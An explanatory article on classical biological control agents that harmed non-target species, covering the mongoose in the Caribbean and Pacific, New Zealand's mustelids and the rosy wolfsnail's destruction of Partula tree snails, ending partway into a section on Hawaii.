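# Biological control agents that became destructive invaders

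## What biological control is and how it can go wrong

Biological control is the use of living organisms to suppress a pest. The organism may be a predator, parasite or pathogen, or an insect that eats the pest if the pest is a weed. In classical biological control, people introduce a natural enemy from elsewhere so that it establishes a permanent population and keeps the pest's numbers low. The released organism is called the agent, and the pest is called the target.

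In the first celebrated case, in 1888–89, entomologists brought the vedalia beetle from Australia to California, where it controlled the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that had almost destroyed the state's citrus industry. *Exotic biological control agents* (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016) reports 7,094 introductions of 2,677 species of invertebrate agent worldwide by 2006. Some of these rescued harvests across whole regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, an imported wasp suppressed the cassava mealybug, which had been destroying up to half of a staple crop that fed 200 million people.

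But an agent is also a foreign species that breeds and spreads, and those are the traits that made the pest a problem. Ecologists have had to consider seriously whether a few agents, including a snail, a mongoose and a toad, can do as much harm as the pests they were released to control.

### Why an imported enemy might work

Almost all invasive species arrive without the predators, parasites and diseases that evolved alongside them (Messing and Wright 2006, *Biological Control of Invasive Species*), and their numbers often climb fast in the new country. The enemy release hypothesis holds that invaders thrive because they have left behind the enemies that limited their numbers at home. If that is right, the obvious remedy is to import one of those enemies. *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions* (Kaufman and Wright 2017) gives this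 as the premise of classical biological control.

Field evidence supports the premise in part. Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured leaf damage on 16 plant species that are native to Europe and introduced in Australia. Across 11,600 estimates, the plants suffered about six and a half times more damage in Europe. All 16 species had more damage there, but the difference was statistically clear in only half of them, and leaf damage does not necessarily limit a plant's numbers. In the wider literature, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, report more evidence against the hypothesis than for it. They cite an analysis in which the advantage lasted as little as 50 years before enemies caught up. Xirocostas and colleagues looked for such a decline and did not find one.

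Even when a pest has escaped its natural enemies, introducing one of them may not control it. Yearly mortality among the zebra mussels that invaded the Hudson River rose from 46% to over 99% in twenty years, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not change, because enough young survived to replace the dead. In *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017) use the case to warn that an agent has to kill its target faster than the target can replace its losses.

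The mussels are an exception to the boom-and-bust pattern that many ecologists expect of invaders. In this pattern, an invading population rises rapidly, then falls steeply with or without human action, and afterwards persists at a much lower level or disappears. The usual explanation is that the invader accumulates enemies, as some arrive late from its home range and some local species become better at attacking it. Importing a biological control agent is a way to bring about the decline sooner.

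If invading populations reliably crashed on their own, nobody would need a biological control agent, but ecologists disagree about how often these busts happen. Strayer and colleagues used simulated data to show that the common measure, the drop from the highest count to a later low, indicates busts in noisy records where none occurred. Using a better method, Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, still found booms and busts in over 75% of the cases they analysed among waterbirds on Spanish wetlands. These were native birds returning to restored habitat, so the pattern can arise even when a species hasn't escaped its natural enemies.

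A deliberate population crash may not last. Two viruses released against rabbits in Australia, one in the 1950s and one in 1995, each cut rabbit densities by more than 90%. The rabbits and viruses then evolved in response to each other, and the rabbits recovered, according to *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations*.

### From search to spread

In a classical programme, researchers first identify the pest, work out where it came from and survey that region for whatever attacks it there. Hoddle, Warner and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, stress that misidentifying the pest can make the project fail, since an enemy of one species may not attack a close relative. Climate also matters. Among wasps released in the United States against a whitefly, those that became established came from places with an average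 climate match of about 75%, compared with 67% or less for those that failed, although some with a match of 80% also failed.

The researchers then import the candidates, under permit, into a quarantine laboratory, where they breed them and rid the colony of diseases and hyperparasitoids, which are parasites of the parasite. They have to remove these organisms because they would weaken the agent and might be dangerous themselves. But this also means that the agent enters the new country without its own enemies, which is the condition that causes invasions according to the enemy release hypothesis.

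Staff next offer the candidate other species, usually relatives of the target, to establish its host range, the set of species it can live on. A specialist accepts one species or a few closely related ones, while a generalist accepts many kinds of prey or host. These tests often take years, and the pest keeps spreading in the meantime. *Proactive classical biological control of Lycorma delicatula* proposes to avoid this delay by testing enemies before the pest arrives.

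Once the authorities give permission, the programme rears the agent and releases it where the pest is. The released agents are meant to breed, and their descendants are meant to control the pest. The agent is established when its population reproduces and persists without further releases. It then disperses and follows the pest, including beyond the district that requested it. The review *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* criticizes risk assessors for not routinely considering spread beyond the intended range.

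The last step is evaluation, which involves checking how far the agent has spread and what has happened to the pest. Programmes have often neglected this step, and Hajek and colleagues identify the scarcity of monitoring after release as a weakness of the field.

Some releases are meant to be temporary. In augmentative control, growers release agents periodically, either in numbers large enough to control the pest directly or in smaller numbers early in the season, so that their offspring control it for a few generations. Companies sell more than 230 species of invertebrates for this purpose, many of them for greenhouses. But agents can establish permanently even when growers don't intend them to. The harlequin ladybird (*Harmonia axyridis*), an Asian predator that both growers and classical programmes used against aphids, became established in Europe and North America, where it damages fruit,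 taints wine and displaces native ladybirds.

Self-reproduction makes the classical method both appealing and dangerous. When a farmer stops spraying a pesticide, its benefits end, and so do most of its drawbacks. An established agent keeps working at no charge, finds pests that no one has mapped and, in successful cases, becomes scarce as the pest does. But it also keeps working even if people want it gone. *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species* describes the effects of classical agents as permanent and irreversible. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, write that an agent with harmful side effects will be difficult or impossible to eradicate.

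### Four outcomes, which can overlap

After a release, the agent may die out, establish without reducing the pest, control the pest, or harm other species. Dying out is the most common result. Messing and Wright cite older tallies in which about a third of attempts led to establishment and 16% to complete control. Van Lenteren and Bueno found a similar pattern in a database for Latin America, where 128 of 387 introduced exotic species established and 57 of those significantly reduced their target.

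The success rate of biological control is higher when counted by pest than by attempt, because programmes often try several agents against the same pest. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* (Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2010, 6,158 introductions against 588 insect pests had brought 172 of them, or 29%, under control.

A biological control agent can succeed against its target and still harm other species. The South American cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was highly effective against invasive prickly pear in several countries, but it now threatens rare native cacti in the United States, which it reached after releases in the Caribbean. Van Lenteren and Bueno judge that the mongoose and the cane toad both helped control pests in the Caribbean but also did damage there. An agent that fails to control its target can also do harm, because it may still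 be abundant.

### Direct and indirect harm

A non-target effect is any effect of the agent on a species other than the target. The effect is direct when the agent eats, infects or poisons something it was not released to attack. A European fly, *Compsilura concinnata*, brought to North America to control the spongy moth, has been found in more than 100 native species of moth and butterfly. Generalists carry most of this risk, but early practitioners often chose them deliberately because they might control several pests at once and could survive on native insects while the pest was rare. A record of attack does not by itself show that a population was harmed. Messing and Wright note that losing some individuals may have no effect on a population, and that very few studies have collected the data to tell.

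Indirect effects pass through other species. An agent can compete with native predators for food, as the harlequin ladybird does. It can also cause apparent competition, in which one prey species harms another by feeding a predator they share. Dickie and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of two plants that share a herbivore but do not compete for anything. In models of this type, a rare plant population grows at its own rate, *r*, and loses members to herbivores at rate *aP*, where *P* is the number of herbivores and *a* measures how readily each one attacks. The plant can recover only while *r* is greater than *aP*. A fast-growing invader can support so many herbivores that *aP* rises above the *r* of a slow-growing native. In Dickie and colleagues' simulation, the native lived alongside the herbivores until the invader arrived, then declined rapidly.

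A generalist agent is a danger to a slow-breeding native animal because the pest keeps the agent fed, so the agent does not starve when the native becomes scarce.

Specialists can do indirect harm too. In *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, Pearson and Callaway (2006) studied a case in Montana. Two species of gall fly were released in North America in the early 1970s against the weed spotted knapweed and a close relative, and have attacked only those two plants since. Their larvae reduced spotted knapweed's seed production but not its spread, and the flies became as superabundant as the plant. The larvae spend the winter in the seedheads, where deer mice eat them, and they make up 85% of the mice's diet in the key winter months. Deer mice carry Sin Nombre virus, which causes a deadly lung disease in humans.

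Over three springs the researchers trapped 694 adult mice at eight sites, on plots with dense or sparse knapweed, and tested their blood. Mice with antibodies to the virus were more than three times as abundant where the weed and its flies were dense. A drought in 2000 helped to separate the effect of the flies from that of the plants. It cut the number of larvae by about 70% without reducing the knapweed cover. The next spring the weedy plots held no more mice than the others, but in the following two springs they held about twice as many. This pattern suggests that the weed alone does not explain the difference. However, the difference in infected mice was barely statistically significant (*P* = 0.049), and the study measured infection only in mice.

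In *Indirect nontarget effects of host-specific biological control agents* (2005), Pearson and Callaway suggest, based on theory, that an agent's side effects grow with its abundance, and that moderately successful agents become the most abundant. A very effective specialist destroys its own food supply and becomes rare, while a moderately effective one always has plenty to eat.

*Response to Thomas et al* (2004) also describes two other indirect routes. Native animals that have come to depend on a weed may suffer when an agent removes it, and a plant under attack may respond in ways that make it a stronger competitor. Critics replied that such compensation and the feeding of other animals do not arise when the target is an insect or other invertebrate, so the knapweed case may not apply to every kind of pest.

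### What would count as comparable harm

Harm "as great as the pest's" can be measured by species lost, area affected, money or reversibility, and these measures rank cases differently. Agents look less harmful when the measure is money. *The expanding science of biological invasions* (Waller, 2026) reports that invasive species cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars, but much of what agents destroy has no price, so hardly any agent will match a serious crop pest in financial terms.

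Measuring harm by species lost, rather than by area affected or crops damaged, can reverse the ranking of agents. A plantation pest may cause no extinctions, whereas a predator on a single island can eliminate an endemic species, one found nowhere else, within a very small area. Unlike a ruined harvest, that loss is permanent, even if the agent's population later collapses.

Hajek and colleagues insist on weighing an agent's side effects against the damage from the pest and from whatever people would otherwise have used against it, often insecticide. That is reasonable, but nobody observes what the pest would have done if left alone. The people who benefit from a release may also not be the ones it harms. A sugar planter, for example, profits from fewer rats even if the agent also wipes out ground-nesting birds.

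The debate over harm keeps returning to a small number of releases:

| Agent | Target | Place and date of release |
|---|---|---|
| Small Indian mongoose | Rats in sugar cane | Jamaica, 1872; Hawaii, 1883 |
| Cane toad | Insect pests of sugar cane | Caribbean islands, around 1830; Queensland, 1935 |
| Rosy wolfsnail | Giant African snail | Hawaii, 1955; Moorea (French Polynesia), 1977 |
| *Compsilura concinnata* (parasitic fly) | Spongy moth | North-eastern United States, 1906 |
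| *Cactoblastis cactorum* (cactus moth) | Prickly pear cacti | Queensland, 1926; Caribbean, 1957 |
| *Rhinocyllus conicus* (flowerhead weevil) | Introduced thistles | Canada, 1968; United States, 1969 |
| *Urophora* gall flies | Spotted and diffuse knapweed | North America, early 1970s |

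## Mammals released against rats and rabbits

The small Indian mongoose weighs 300 to 900 grams and comes from southern Asia. Its range there runs from Iraq to Myanmar, according to *The globally invasive small Indian mongoose Urva auropunctata is likely to spread*. Between 1872 and 1979, people released it on at least 45 islands, mostly to kill rats in sugar cane and sometimes to kill venomous snakes. Hays and Conant (2007), in *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species*, write that people have deliberately introduced it into the wild more widely than any other mammal.

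Mongooses eat rats, but also insects, crabs, fruit, eggs, lizards, frogs and birds. When rats are scarce, a mongoose can eat something else, so it doesn't need to search out the last of them, and mongoose numbers don't fall when rat numbers do. Mongooses also hunt by day and rarely climb, while rats are mostly active at night and some nest in trees. Ground-nesting birds, reptiles and amphibians are often easier to catch than rats.

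The animal's scientific name has changed several times, which can make one species look like three. Older papers call it *Herpestes auropunctatus*. Hays and Conant treated it as the same species as the Javan mongoose and called it *Herpestes javanicus*. Taxonomists now separate the two and place all Asian mongooses in the genus *Urva*, so the invader is now called *Urva auropunctata*.

### Nine mongooses in Jamaica

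*Rats and the Mongoose in Jamaica* (Lewis, 1953) reports that by 1870 a large sugar estate in Jamaica was losing about a fifth of its produce to rats. Planters had already tried ferrets, but burrowing fleas killed them. They had also tried cane toads, which a planter brought from Barbados in 1844, but the toads ate chickens and eggs. An ant from Cuba killed young rats, but also chicks, puppies and even calves. Some estates bought captive-bred mongooses in London, but one owner complained that they were "literally afraid of a rat."

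William Bancroft Espeut, who owned the Spring Garden estate, got his mongooses directly from India. His wife had kept a pet mongoose in Ceylon and had often seen it kill rats. On 13 February 1872 he received four males and five females, one of them pregnant, for £9, and released them around his cane fields and house. In *On the Acclimatization of the Indian Mungoos in Jamaica* (1882), Espeut reports that rats were doing much less damage within six months, and that after two years he spent almost nothing on killing them. Local people trapped mongooses on his land and sold them to other planters. Within ten years mongooses were abundant all over Jamaica, up to 5,000 feet.

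Espeut put the mongoose's benefit to Jamaica at more than £150,000 a year. The government botanist, Daniel Morris, thought £100,000 a safe minimum, but Lewis gives an estimate of only £45,000 from about the same time. Espeut also credited the mongoose with a tenfold rise in cocoa exports between 1875 and 1880, since rats had made the crop impossible to grow. He admitted that quail and other ground-nesting birds had declined.

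In 1890 the governor of Jamaica appointed a commission to consider reducing the number of mongooses. Some of its members concluded that the animals' harm to the island as a whole outweighed their benefit to one class. Apart from the wildlife, small proprietors and peasants suffered most, because mongooses took their poultry.

### From Jamaica to the Pacific

Espeut and others shipped mongooses to Cuba, Puerto Rico, Grenada, Barbados and St Croix. Descendants of the Jamaican animals reached 29 Caribbean islands and the northern coast of South America. In Barbados, a law protecting mongooses came into force in 1881, but by 1905 the government was offering threepence for each one killed (Holmes, 2023, *A plague of weasels and ticks*).

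W. H. Purvis, a plantation owner, made the first release in Hawaii with seven mongooses he brought from India and Africa in September 1883. He assured the Pacific Commercial Advertiser (*Mongoose, where it all began, 1883*) that they would not molest poultry. The same year, planters at Hilo sent a man to Jamaica, and he returned with 72 more, according to newspaper reports collected in *Did The Mongoose Idea Work?* (Young, 2020). The planters of Hāmākua imported their own in 1885. One shipment was meant for Kauaʻi, but somebody kicked the crate off the dock for unknown reasons, and mongooses apparently never established there. Sugar planters also took Jamaican mongooses to Viti Levu in Fiji in 1883, and later introductions reached Vanua Levu.

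The Japanese releases had a different target, the habu, a venomous pit viper. People introduced mongooses to Okinawa in 1910 and to Amami-Oshima in 1979. The Amami-Oshima population grew from 30 animals to between 5,400 and 6,800 by 2000, according to *Evaluating the "recovery level" of endangered species without prior information*. The paper calls the mongoose's ability to control the habu equivocal. Japan later began a long campaign to eradicate mongooses from Amami-Oshima.

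The way the mongoose lives in its new range helps explain such growth. Females can become pregnant at four months. Radio-tracking on Oʻahu showed females using about 1.4 hectares each, compared with the 26 to 115 hectares biologists would expect for a carnivore of this size. Hays and Conant suspect that introduced populations are abnormally dense. In Hawaii the mongoose has no natural predators and few parasites or diseases, as the enemy release hypothesis predicts for a successful invader.

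### What mongooses eat

Hays and Conant compiled studies that measured diet from droppings or stomach contents. The figures are approximate percentages by mass.

| Place | Samples | Mammals | Birds | Reptiles and amphibians | Invertebrates | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 4,404 | 10 | 4 | 19 | 44 | 23 |
| Korčula (Croatia) | 126 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 45 |
| Hawaii | 86 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 45 | 18 |
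| Puerto Rico | 56 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 70 | 11 |
| St Croix | 36 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 59 | 11 |

Invertebrates were the largest item everywhere except Korčula, where the researchers sampled in midwinter, when fruit was plentiful and insects were few. Most of the mammals eaten were rats and mice. The Fijian study, by far the largest, also compared habitats. Rats were the most common food in droppings from cane fields, crabs in those from mangrove forest, and cockroaches in those from towns. Mongooses therefore ate the target rats in the cane fields, but could live just as well elsewhere on other food.

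The small percentages for birds are weak evidence that mongooses do them little harm. A rare bird can lose most of its nests to mongooses and still make up a negligible part of their diet. These studies also took place decades after the releases, when the most vulnerable prey may already have disappeared.

### Did they control the rats?

Hays and Conant found that most published accounts contradict the popular story in Hawaii that the mongoose failed to control rats because it hunts by day and they come out at night. Several writers between 1925 and 1945 described it as an excellent killer of rats in cane fields, and the mongoose became unnecessary only when plantations developed better poisoning methods. On Trinidad, a researcher reported in 1931 that rats, once a major pest, were rare in the cane. The newspapers that Young quotes also describe a sharp fall in damage, and one reported in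 1921 that rats were generally a worse problem on mongoose-free Kauaʻi than on the other islands. Van Lenteren and Bueno also judge the Caribbean mongooses favourably, although they cite only a book about the cane toad as evidence.

Berentsen, Johnson and colleagues (2015), however, write flatly in *Exposure to Rabies in Small Indian Mongooses (Herpestes auropunctatus) from Two Regions* that mongooses failed to suppress rats. The best support for that view comes from St Croix, where in the early 1950s rats were still destroying 25% of the crop in some cane fields, and parts of the island had as many as 50 black rats per hectare.

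Much of the disagreement may come from treating rats as one pest. Brown rats nest on the ground, and black rats usually nest in trees. In Puerto Rico, brown rats are common only in urban areas without mongooses, while black rats live alongside mongooses. A census on St Croix and Jamaica also found more black rats and fewer brown ones where there were mongooses. Lewis writes that Jamaican rats took refuge in coconut trees. Black rats nest in trees on mongoose-free islands too, so it is more likely that one species replaced another than that rats changed their behaviour. Quinn and Whisson (2004), in *The Mongoose in the Caribbean*, also report that black rat populations stabilised and then increased, which they attribute to the rats' climbing and nocturnal habits. The difference in active hours between rats and mongooses is therefore probably part of the explanation, but it did not protect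 rats that nested within a mongoose's reach.

The rat that Espeut considered most destructive, the "cane-piece rat", nested in old walls and in holes in banks, which would have made it easy prey for the mongoose. But Holmes notes that it may already have been dying out in the 1870s, because the larger brown rat was displacing it, so the mongoose may not have been the only cause of its decline.

Nobody seems to have counted Jamaica's rats before and after the release. Even the 1890 commission relied largely on what planters said. But planters on several islands had money at stake and reported the same thing, so it is unlikely that they all imagined it. Most likely, mongooses greatly reduced rat damage in many cane fields at first, and the benefit lasted on some islands but faded on others as black rats increased.

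The early savings appear not to have been large compared with the later costs. *Mongoose (Urva auropunctata)*, from Hawaii's natural resources department (DLNR), cites a 1999 estimate that mongooses cause $50 million of damage a year in Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Morris's £100,000 in savings was worth about $8.3 million in 2007 money. The two figures cover different islands and centuries, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

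### Which losses were the mongoose's doing

Hays and Conant attributed only three extinctions to the mongoose with any confidence, and they saw room for doubt in each: the barred-wing rail of Fiji, the Jamaica petrel and a snake called the Hispaniola racer. The evidence is fairly strong for the rail, which was common in 1875 and vanished within a few years of the mongoose's arrival in 1883. The timing is less clear for the petrel, which was abundant in the late eighteenth century and last seen in 1893, leaving a long period in which other causes could have contributed.

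Mongooses were also blamed for disappearances that predate their arrival. The Jamaican poorwill, which some naturalists counted among the mongoose's victims, was last seen in 1859, thirteen years before Espeut's release. Snakes on St Croix and Nevis disappeared more than twenty years before mongooses got there. Some other supposed victims had survived. The bridled quail dove of St Croix, which naturalists thought extinct in 1921, had moved its nests from the ground into the trees and become fairly common.

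Even where the dates fit, rats, cats, dogs, pigs and forest clearance were usually present too. Quinn and Whisson call the evidence against the mongoose primarily circumstantial. Hays and Conant note that it reached most islands late, after earlier arrivals had already done much of the damage, and they think this may explain why so few extinctions are attributed to it. In Hawaii, wildlife officials list eight endangered birds among its prey, but land managers who find a raided nest can rarely tell which mammal raided it. One Hawaiian study, however, found the remains of endangered petrels in 5 of 86 mongoose droppings.

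Comparisons between islands provide better evidence. Four bird species that were once common in Fiji have disappeared from every island with mongooses but persist on islands without them. Fiji's two largest skinks vanished from Viti Levu and Vanua Levu within a few years of the mongoose's arrival but survive elsewhere. When researchers counted day-active lizards on 18 Pacific islands, they found nearly 100 times as many on the 11 without mongooses as on the seven with them. Islands also differ in other ways; Viti Levu and Vanua Levu, for example, are the largest in Fiji. On Amami-Oshima, researchers compared areas within a single island and found that seven native vertebrate species were scarcer near the release points, where mongooses were densest.

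There has also been one direct experiment, in which a biologist added five pairs of mongooses to a 5.5-hectare Caribbean island. Within a year, a species of ground lizard had disappeared. Apparently as a result, geckos and the cactus moth *Cactoblastis* became more common, and the island's prickly pear population crashed. The experiment shows that mongooses alone can eliminate a reptile species from a very small island, but it can't establish what happened on Jamaica or Hispaniola.

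The outcome also depends on whether the prey has somewhere to hide. The St Croix ground lizard lived alongside mongooses for 90 years and disappeared from the island only when people tore up the sidewalks that were its last refuge. According to the 1931 study, Trinidad had lost no bird species in 61 years with mongooses.

Many Jamaicans also blamed mongooses for a plague of ticks in the 1890s, reasoning that the mongooses had eaten the birds and lizards that used to eat the ticks. Holmes finds no compelling evidence for this and thinks the island's growing cattle industry is a likelier cause.

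### Rabies

Mongooses in the Caribbean probably caught rabies from dogs. *Modeling Mongoose Rabies in the Caribbean* reports that the mongoose viruses in Puerto Rico, Cuba and Grenada descend from separate introductions of dog rabies. The first confirmed case in a mongoose in the Western Hemisphere was in Puerto Rico in 1950, according to *Home range overlap between small Indian mongooses and free roaming domestic dogs*. The mongoose is now the main wildlife reservoir of rabies on those three islands and on Hispaniola, meaning that the virus persists in mongooses and can spread from them to other animals.

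Estimates of the mongoose's share of reported rabies cases in Puerto Rico range from just over 45% to 80%. The share is high partly because vaccination had greatly reduced rabies in domestic animals by the late 1960s. Berentsen and colleagues tested blood from 112 mongooses in two parts of the island and found rabies antibodies in 44 (39%). They found no virus in mouth swabs from 147 animals. Many mongooses had evidently been exposed to the virus and survived, and few if any were shedding it at the time. Of the biting mongooses sent for testing between 2005 and 2008, 97% were rabid, but a mongoose that bites is much more likely to be sick than one caught in a trap.

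Trinidad has had mongooses since the 1870s, and *The History of Rabies in Trinidad* records none with confirmed rabies. The colony quarantined imported dogs for at least six months, and its mongooses may also have been too sparse for the virus to become established. So releasing mongooses did not make rabies inevitable, but it gave the virus a wild host that was harder to vaccinate than dogs.

### Ferrets, stoats and weasels in New Zealand

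Espeut marvelled in 1882 that Australia and New Zealand had not imported mongooses to destroy their rabbits. Australians made determined attempts to introduce them in 1883 and 1884, but the animals did not establish a lasting population. New Zealand turned instead to mustelids, the family that includes ferrets, stoats and weasels. Holmes reports that enthusiasts for acclimatization, a movement to settle useful foreign species in the colonies, introduced them in 1884 against the explicit advice of the Cambridge zoologist Alfred Newton.

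Stoats and ferrets readily kill rabbits and are active when rabbits are, with stoats hunting both by day and by night. Stoats also climb well and enter holes, so they can reach nests that a mongoose would usually miss. New Zealand's birds had evolved with no land mammals except bats, and many nest in burrows, in tree holes or on the ground. Stoats spread into the forests, far from the sheep pastures that the rabbits were damaging, and became a major killer of kiwi chicks and hole-nesting forest birds.

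## How the rosy wolfsnail exterminated Partula snails

The evidence against the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), a predatory land snail, is much stronger than the evidence against mongooses, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the rats, cats and farmers that usually reached islands before them. Biologists had already mapped the native tree snails of Moorea, in French Polynesia, in detail when the wolfsnail arrived there in 1977, so they could follow the losses from one valley to the next.

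The tree snails belonged to the genus *Partula*, in the Pacific island family Partulidae. Moorea is only about 12 km across, but it had seven species of *Partula* found nowhere else. As many as four could live in the same place without interbreeding, yet each seemed to hybridize with another somewhere on the island. This made them unusually useful for studying how one species becomes two, and zoologists had worked on them for more than a century.

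### How the wolfsnail hunts

The wolfsnail is native to Florida and nearby regions. It follows other snails' slime trails to find them, then swallows small snails whole and eats larger ones piece by piece. Because a trail is much longer than the snail that leaves it, the wolfsnail can find prey that are scarce or well hidden. Trails can also lead it up trees. *Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents* (Gerlach, Barker and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph from Hawaii of a wolfsnail two metres up a tree that held the last known population of a native snail.

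The wolfsnail prefers small snails, which are quicker and easier to eat than large ones, and this was a serious drawback in a predator meant to control the giant African snail (*Lissachatina fulica*). Justin Gerlach's web page *The current status of Partula snails* claims that the wolfsnail "ignored its intended target", which is large and tough, and ate the small, tender *Partula* instead. Wolfsnails do eat giant African snails, so "ignored" is too strong, but they prefer native species on Mauritius too.

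Genetic work published in 2017 showed that the name *Euglandina rosea* covers at least two species, which differ in shell colour and shape. Agriculture departments had spread both without knowing they were different species, and both reached Hawaii and the Society Islands, the group that includes Moorea and Tahiti. Nobody yet knows whether the two species tolerate the same temperatures.

Wolfsnails lay 25 to 35 eggs in a clutch, while *Partula* snails bear live young one at a time. Gerlach and colleagues report that Moorea's *P. taeniata* matures in a little under a year and produces 16 to 18 young a year. *Achatinella mustelina*, a Hawaiian tree snail, takes three to five years to mature and produces about seven. *Partula* breed slowly for animals that must replace losses to a new predator. Tillier and Clarke (1983), in *Lutte biologique et destruction du patrimoine génétique*, describe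 them as fast breeders, which is true for a geneticist raising them in a laboratory.

*Partula* also had not evolved alongside a predator like the rosy wolfsnail. Snail species that have long lived among predatory snails tend to have defensive behaviours and breed quickly, but many Pacific island snails lack both traits.

### The release on Moorea

In 1967 someone brought giant African snails to Tahiti to breed them for food. The snails escaped, spread to Moorea and other islands, and damaged crops and gardens. On Moorea they got into houses, and people once removed two wheelbarrow-loads from the walls of one home. The public demanded action, and the South Pacific Commission, a regional intergovernmental body, recommended releasing the wolfsnail. Mollusc specialists had been warning against such releases since 1955, and one of them, J. B. Burch, had warned French Polynesia's agricultural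 service in 1970.

The rosy wolfsnail was released on Moorea on 16 March 1977 in an orange plantation at Paopao, with the approval of two government agricultural services. *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control* (Clarke, Murray and Johnson, 1984) reports that the wolfsnails moved into the surrounding forest and that their range advanced by about 1.2 km a year between 1980 and 1982.

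The paper gives the area they occupied by 1980 as about 4 km², "very nearly a third of the island," but the figure is almost certainly a misprint for 40 km². If the island is treated as a circle 12 km across, it covers 113 km², and a third of that is about 38 km². A population that spread outwards in all directions at 1.2 km a year for three years would cover about 41 km².

The researchers put four *P. taeniata* in a plastic lunch-box with one wolfsnail, which ate them all within 24 hours. This test shows only that a wolfsnail will eat *Partula* that cannot get away. Their field survey is more informative. In 1982 they returned to places where they had collected large samples in 1967 and 1980. Wherever the wolfsnail had arrived, they found no *Partula* except a few scattered *P. exigua* or hybrids between that species and *P. taeniata*. Four species had vanished from the north-east of the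 island, including *P. aurantia*, which had lived nowhere else.

The losses changed how biologists classified the survivors. *P. suturalis* and *P. tohiveana* lived side by side as separate species in some places, but a chain of intermediate populations linked them elsewhere. The wolfsnail destroyed the intermediate populations, leaving two fully separate species.

### The predicted extinctions

Clarke and colleagues knew how fast the predator was advancing and where each kind of *Partula* lived, so they estimated when it would reach the last population of each. They published expected extinction dates for 14 species and subspecies. The table below gives the date for the last surviving form of each species, along with the category that Gerlach's status page reports from the Red List, the international register of threatened species.

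| Species | Predicted extinction in the wild | Red List category |
|---|---|---|
| *P. aurantia* | Already extinct | Extinct |
| *P. tohiveana* | 1984 | Extinct in the wild |
| *P. mirabilis* | 1985 | Extinct in the wild |
| *P. mooreana* | 1985 | Extinct in the wild |
| *P. suturalis* | 1986–87 | Extinct in the wild |
| *P. taeniata* | 1986–87 | Critically endangered |
| *P. exigua* | Uncertain | Extinct |

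In June and July 1987, two biologists spent three weeks searching 16 valleys on Moorea for surviving *Partula*. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) reports that they searched the most likely refuges and found none. Wolfsnails were at or near the ridge crest in all four valleys where the biologists climbed that high, and in all three of the valleys they searched that terrain might have isolated. Clarke had seen the last *Partula* in Haapiti Valley in November 1986.

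The forecast for the whole island was therefore accurate to within about a year. The survey could not check most of the dates predicted for individual species, because it took place after all of them had passed or were due. *P. exigua*, the only species without a predicted date, had also disappeared. It had no captive population, so it was the first of the seven to become completely extinct.

The 1987 conclusion was slightly too pessimistic, because biologists later found small remnant populations of *P. taeniata* and a single snail closely related to *P. suturalis*.

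### Evidence that the wolfsnail was responsible

*Partula* were abundant before the wolfsnail arrived. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s found 3,500 to 12,600 adults per hectare on Moorea and 763 to 13,200 on Tahiti. Gerlach and colleagues find no sign of decline in the Society Islands before the wolfsnail's arrival, although nobody had measured the populations before 1962. Populations then collapsed in one place after another as the wolfsnail spread. On Raiatea, all but one *Partula* species disappeared within 12 years of its arrival. On Tahiti, where releases began in 1974, the wolfsnail took 13 years to spread through the lowlands, and by then only scattered groups of *Partula* survived there.

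In 1987 Huahine still had no wolfsnails, and two of its species, *P. varia* and *P. rosea*, were flourishing even though people collected their shells for jewellery. Murray and colleagues saw no reason to worry about a third, the rare mountain species *P. arguta*. Wolfsnails had reached the island by 1991. The Red List now classes *P. varia* and *P. rosea* as extinct in the wild and *P. arguta* as extinct.

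*From 61 species to five* (Coote and Loève, 2003) reports that villages also lost their livelihoods and that the artisans' association folded.

In the 1990s, conservationists returned captive-bred *Partula* to a fenced enclosure on Moorea. The barrier failed, and wolfsnails got in and killed the whole population. This accident is the closest thing to an experiment, and it shows that wolfsnails can eliminate *Partula* from a small area of natural habitat, which the lunch-box test could not show.

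In the Society Islands, the losses of partulid snails match the wolfsnail's arrival so closely that no other cause is a serious alternative. The wolfsnail does not explain every partulid decline elsewhere in the Pacific. Partulids declined on three of the Marquesas Islands where nobody had recorded wolfsnails, and in American Samoa some declines began before the wolfsnail's release.

### How many species died out

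Gerlach and colleagues attribute the extinction of 30 Partulidae species in the Society Islands to the wolfsnail. Other counts range from 11 to more than 50, partly because they cover different places and treat captive survivors differently.

*Deconstructing an infamous extinction crisis* (Haponski, Lee and Ó Foighil, 2019) gives the lowest count of lost species, 11 of 18 *Partula*, but covers only Moorea and Tahiti. Coote and Loève start with 61 species and thought only five remained in the wild. Another 15 were in captivity, so at least 41 had apparently died out. Gerlach's own web pages give higher totals than the 2020 review. One page, titled *Euglandina rosea*, attributes 52 complete extinctions among the Partulidae to the wolfsnail. His status page gives at least 50 for *Partula* alone, but its Red List categories for the whole Pacific include only 35 extinct species and eight extinct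 in the wild.

Changes in classification probably explain much of the remaining difference. Zoologists have described some 150 species of *Partula*, while the status page lists 65. They described nine species on Moorea and later reduced them to seven. Haponski and colleagues also warn that the accepted species, their shells and their DNA often do not match.

The best supported estimate is that thirty Partula species went extinct in the Society Islands, since it comes from a recent review that compared the losses with the rosy wolfsnail's arrival on each island. More species than that have disappeared from the wild, but some of them survive in captivity.

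### Hawaii and the worldwide total

Hawaii received the wolfsnail earlier, in 1955, when officials released 616 at three sites on Oahu. Within three years they had collected 12,000 from these areas to send to other parts of Oahu, other Hawaiian islands and elsewhere.

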